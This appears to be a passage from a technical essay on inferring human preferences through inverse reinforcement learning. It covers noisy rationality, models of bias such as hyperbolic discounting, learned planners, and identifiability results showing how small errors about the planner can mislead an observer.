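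Even a high score does not determine the whole utility function. Kosoy had conjectured conditions under which it would be essentially unique. A reader asked about a Go program that rates some strange position at −1.01 instead of −1, which should not change its winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that her conjecture was false as stated. If the agent never takes some action, setting the utility of everything that follows it to zero leaves the policy optimal. The change adds bits to the description, so the original function still ranks higher under the formula. But a helper might want to recommend actions that the person never takes, and the person's behaviour provides no direct evidence of how they value what would follow.

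### Other measures of goal-directedness

*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* uses a similar correction for luck. It gives a policy credit for reaching a goal, subtracts the goal's "triviality", and averages the result. Triviality depends on how soon a policy that acts at random would probably reach the goal. Time matters because a random walker in a small town will eventually reach every street, so every destination would look equally trivial if triviality depended only on the chance of ever arriving.

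*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, not by how well the agent achieves it. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, sees cheese to the left or the right, and moves. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. A model that assumes the mouse seeks cheese with that success rate predicts each move 0.28 bits better, on average, than guessing. A goal that values all outcomes equally predicts no better than guessing and scores zero, so the indifferent account also fails on this measure.

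However, it gives the same score to a mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20 percent of the time, because the models it considers include agents that systematically do badly, and consistent failure is as predictable as consistent success. The measure can therefore show that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it.

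## Assumptions that make preferences inferable

An observer who assumes that animals usually get what they want can infer that a mouse that goes towards cheese 80 percent of the time wants the cheese. Practical methods of inferring preferences all make a similar assumption about the planner, but they differ in how much they assume and in what happens when the assumption is wrong.

### Noisy rationality

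One of the most common assumptions is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Let V(a) be the value of action a, including the later rewards it makes possible. The probability that a person takes it is then

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The number β measures how reliably she chooses the best action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action. With two actions and β = 1, a difference of 2 in value makes the better action e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so she takes it 88 percent of the time.

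An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer values from frequencies. The mouse favours the cheese by 4 to 1, so if β is 1, going towards it is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more than going away. If β is unknown, only the unit of measurement is uncertain. If the assumption is true, an observer can infer from the policy how the person's reward function ranks every possible policy. An observer who assumes perfect choices learns less, because perfect choices show which actions are best but not how the others compare.

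Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose that not smoking is worth 2 more to her than smoking, but she smokes on nine days out of ten. The observer sets β to 1 and, starting from even odds, compares this reward function with one in which smoking is worth 2 more. Each day she smokes multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by 7.4, and the day she abstains divides them by 7.4. After ten days, the observer wrongly concludes that she prefers smoking, at odds of about 8.9 million to 1.

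Allowing for more noise doesn't correct this, because the formula can't represent a mistake that she makes most of the time. For any positive β, it implies that someone who prefers not to smoke abstains more than half the time. The record therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 if she wants to quit, and about 1 in 26 if she wants to smoke and β fits her behaviour.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which planners an observer can mistake for noisily rational ones and still infer what they need. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, the person's real planner must give every action some probability and make the best action the most likely in every situation, a condition the smoker fails. If the observer needs the correct ranking of all policies, they can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfect choice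 cannot be wrong about the planner in any way.

A restaurant menu illustrates the difference between these two aims. Three dishes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a diner, who orders them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 identifies her favourite but infers that the second dish is worth only 0.7 less than the favourite, and the third only 1.8 less. The observer would therefore choose an 80 percent chance of the favourite and a 20 percent chance of the worst dish over a guarantee of the second. By the diner's own values, that gamble is worth 2 less than her favourite on average, while the second dish is worth only 1 less.

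### Models of particular biases

Evans and colleagues replace random mistakes with two specific kinds, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so she takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

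Her behavior also depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* planner expects to stick to her current plan, while a *sophisticated* one predicts her own change of mind. In the example, Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut store and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

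The inference compares possible people, each with a set of values for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate, a level of noise and a type of planning. Every set of values within fixed ranges starts with equal weight. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the combinations that better fit the observed path. If Alice is naive, for example, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the store.

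A false belief could also explain Beth's path. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have gone there for noodles, believing it was open, and then settled for the café. The model includes both this explanation and temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen two earlier trips to the café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The same three of four kinds of explanation ranked highest for the model and the participants, and in both rankings false beliefs and simple preferences came above inconsistent planning.

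In the third experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59 percent, while a model without inconsistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54 percent judged that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the model, because the margin includes an even split and a share of people is not a probability.

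The model also makes a normative assumption by treating impatience as part of the planner, so the café counts as what Alice really wants. Someone else could put the impatience into the reward function and conclude that she wanted doughnuts at that moment and got them. Evans and colleagues tested their model against human judgement, but that comparison shows only that many people separate wishes from mistakes as the model does. They list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

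A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about them from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

### Learning the planner from data

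Listing biases by hand will miss some, so an alternative is to learn the planner from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used a *differentiable* planner, which training can adjust in small steps, like a neural network.

Learning preferences still requires assumptions, because a planner that ignores its reward function can fit any behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt that used two assumptions. The first is that the true planner is close to noisily rational. Training starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour, which favours similar planners over those that work against the person's goals.

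The other assumption is that the observer knows the reward function in some tasks and can train the planner on those. If a woman walks to a red door when someone pays her to reach it, and to a blue door when someone pays her to reach that one, a planner that ignores rewards no longer fits her behavior. These tasks give the observer examples of the same planner working on different reward functions, which a single policy does not provide. But the observer has to assume that she wants the money and that she plans the same way when nobody is paying her.

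Shah and colleagues report that a learned planner could improve inferences compared with a wrong assumption about the person's biases, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, methods will need a middle ground between learning everything and building in known biases. The loss came from the planning software of the time, so better software could reduce it but would not remove the need for assumptions.

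Skalse and Abate have since asked how much any such model could reveal, however well someone builds it.

### What a correct planner can still hide

An observer can know a person's bias exactly and still not learn enough to help her. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe someone deciding whether to join a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining has a utility of −1 for her, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. From home, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she would like to do both. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. She joins and never exercises if she is naive, and doesn't join if she is sophisticated.

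The table compares these rewards with an altered set, whose numbers are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| She goes home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| She joins | −1 | 19 |
| She exercises | −16 | −56 |
| She goes home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| She enjoys the benefits | 30 | 30 |

The two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Under the second, joining is worth 20 more, but both of her options after joining are worth 40 less. From home she counts that loss at half weight, so it cancels the gain from joining. Once she has joined, the loss is the same for both options, so her choice between them doesn't change.

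Suppose a friend wants to help her and ignores discounting. Under the original rewards, joining and exercising adds up to 13, so the friend should encourage her. Under the altered rewards it adds up to −7, so the friend should tell her to stay at home. The friend can't tell which advice is right from anything she does at the gym or on the way there.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, it arises if the helper discounts exponentially but gives the next step a different weight than the person does. For every reward function, there is then another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy by the helper's standard, so the helper could not determine the best policy even from unlimited data on the person's behaviour.

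Simplicity helps a little here, because the original rewards give going home the same value everywhere and so may take a few bits less to describe. Evans and colleagues largely avoid the problem by allowing each restaurant only an immediate and a delayed value, which leaves little room for such alterations.

### What a slightly wrong planner can cost

Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will probably get the rate slightly wrong. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate assumed that a small error in the rate would cause a small error in the result. They tested this in later work.

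*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a distance between reward functions that is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For almost all pairs, the distance is close to 0.5. One of the paper's theorems concerns an observer who assumes the discount rate γ₁ when the person's real rate is γ₂.

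- Let f_γ be a planner that produces the same policy for any two reward functions that differ only by reward shaping at rate γ. Perfect choice and noisy rationality both have this property.
- Suppose that in at least one situation, the person's action affects what happens next.
- Then, if γ₁ ≠ γ₂, an observer who assumes f_γ₁ has no guarantee of inferring a reward function within ε of the true one, for any ε below 0.5.

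The gap between γ₁ and γ₂ can be arbitrarily small. A distance of 0.5 is about what an observer would get by picking a reward function at random, so even a tiny error in the discount rate removes every useful guarantee.

For example, someone who values next year's money at 0.94 of today's is indifferent to borrowing 940 now and repaying 1,000 next year. An observer who assumes she values it at 0.95 calculates that the loan is worth 940 − 950 = −10 to her. If she takes the loan to get something worth 5 to her, the observer infers that it is worth at least 10. If the loan were a thousand times larger, the observer's error would be 10,000. A reward function can contain exchanges between present and future of any size, so the error can outweigh everything else she cares about.

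The same holds for errors about how the world works. Suppose a walker is on a slippery floor, where stepping right takes her right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they explain her behaviour equally well. But on a dry floor, where stepping right always takes her straight right, the step earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. An observer who is wrong about the floor, or about what she believes about it, can therefore infer the opposite of what she wants.

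Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the inferred ranking of two options. If β is 1, a person chooses an option 50.25 percent of the time when it is worth 0.01 more than the alternative, and 49.75 percent of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. Telling these rates apart takes around 160,000 observations. But when a preference is this weak, the person loses little if a helper gets it backwards.

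These results all concern the worst case, so they show that some reward functions would mislead the observer, but not that people have them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might help, as long as the true one is still included. In the extreme case where only one event ever brings reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best.

Simplicity could supply such a restriction. If the person's reward function is probably simple and the observer chooses a simple one that fits, the planner needs to be robust only across simple reward functions. This use of simplicity is more promising than inferring the planner and the reward function together, because fixing the planner already excludes a planner that ignores rewards. But a large loan takes few bits to describe if the sums are round numbers, so a preference for simplicity may not exclude every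 misleading case.

### Judgements that people share

People infer each other's wishes constantly, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their impossibility argument applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They hope that a small set of such normative assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

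An observer could try to recover these assumptions by asking people to judge examples. If nearly everyone says that a woman who leaves her umbrella at home on rainy Mondays has forgotten it, the observer can treat the Monday rule as part of her planner rather than her preferences. With enough judgements, the observer might find a general rule about forgetting that also covers cases nobody has judged.

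Agreement shows that people share an assumption, but not that the assumption is correct. The agreement is also incomplete. Judgements vary between cultures, and in the experiment with the doughnuts and the café, people who saw the same three trips split almost evenly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, so a survey of shared judgements would have missed those biases for most of history.

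Another possibility is to derive the planner from the limits of the human mind. Some apparent mistakes may be the best that a brain with limited computing power could do in the environments where humans evolved. This would give a prior over planners without asking anyone for a judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

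### What people say they want

The smoker could tell the observer that she wants to quit, but to treat her words as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. Talking is behaviour, so a complete policy already includes everything a person would say, and the planner that ignores rewards reproduces her words as easily as her actions. With this assumption, the observer can learn from what she says about situations that never arise and about which of her actions were mistakes.

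Suppose she says every evening for ten days that she wants to quit, and the observer assumes that each statement has an independent 90 percent chance of being right. The statements favour quitting by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Under noisy rationality, her actions favoured smoking by 8.9 million to 1, so the combined odds are about 390 to 1 that she wants to quit. If each statement has only a 70 percent chance of being right, the combined odds are about 1,900 to 1 that she wants to smoke. The observer can't measure how reliable her statements are without already knowing what she wants.

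Another assumption is that a person's errors are independent, but someone who is wrong about herself on Monday will probably be wrong in the same way on Tuesday. What people say about their values can also change with the order of the questions. Even so, the assumption that people's considered statements about their wishes are usually right is short and applies to many situations, whereas a list of biases needs a new entry for each kind of mistake.

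Language models could provide a prior over goals in a similar way, because they learn from a huge number of written explanations of why people act as they do. ROTE already uses one to propose programs for a person's behaviour, and an observer could ask for likely goals and mistakes instead. The model would probably rate "she forgot her umbrella" as far more likely than "she wants to get wet", even though both fit her actions. Its ratings would depend on the judgements of the people who wrote its training data, so the observer would still be assuming that those people distinguish wishes from mistakes correctly.
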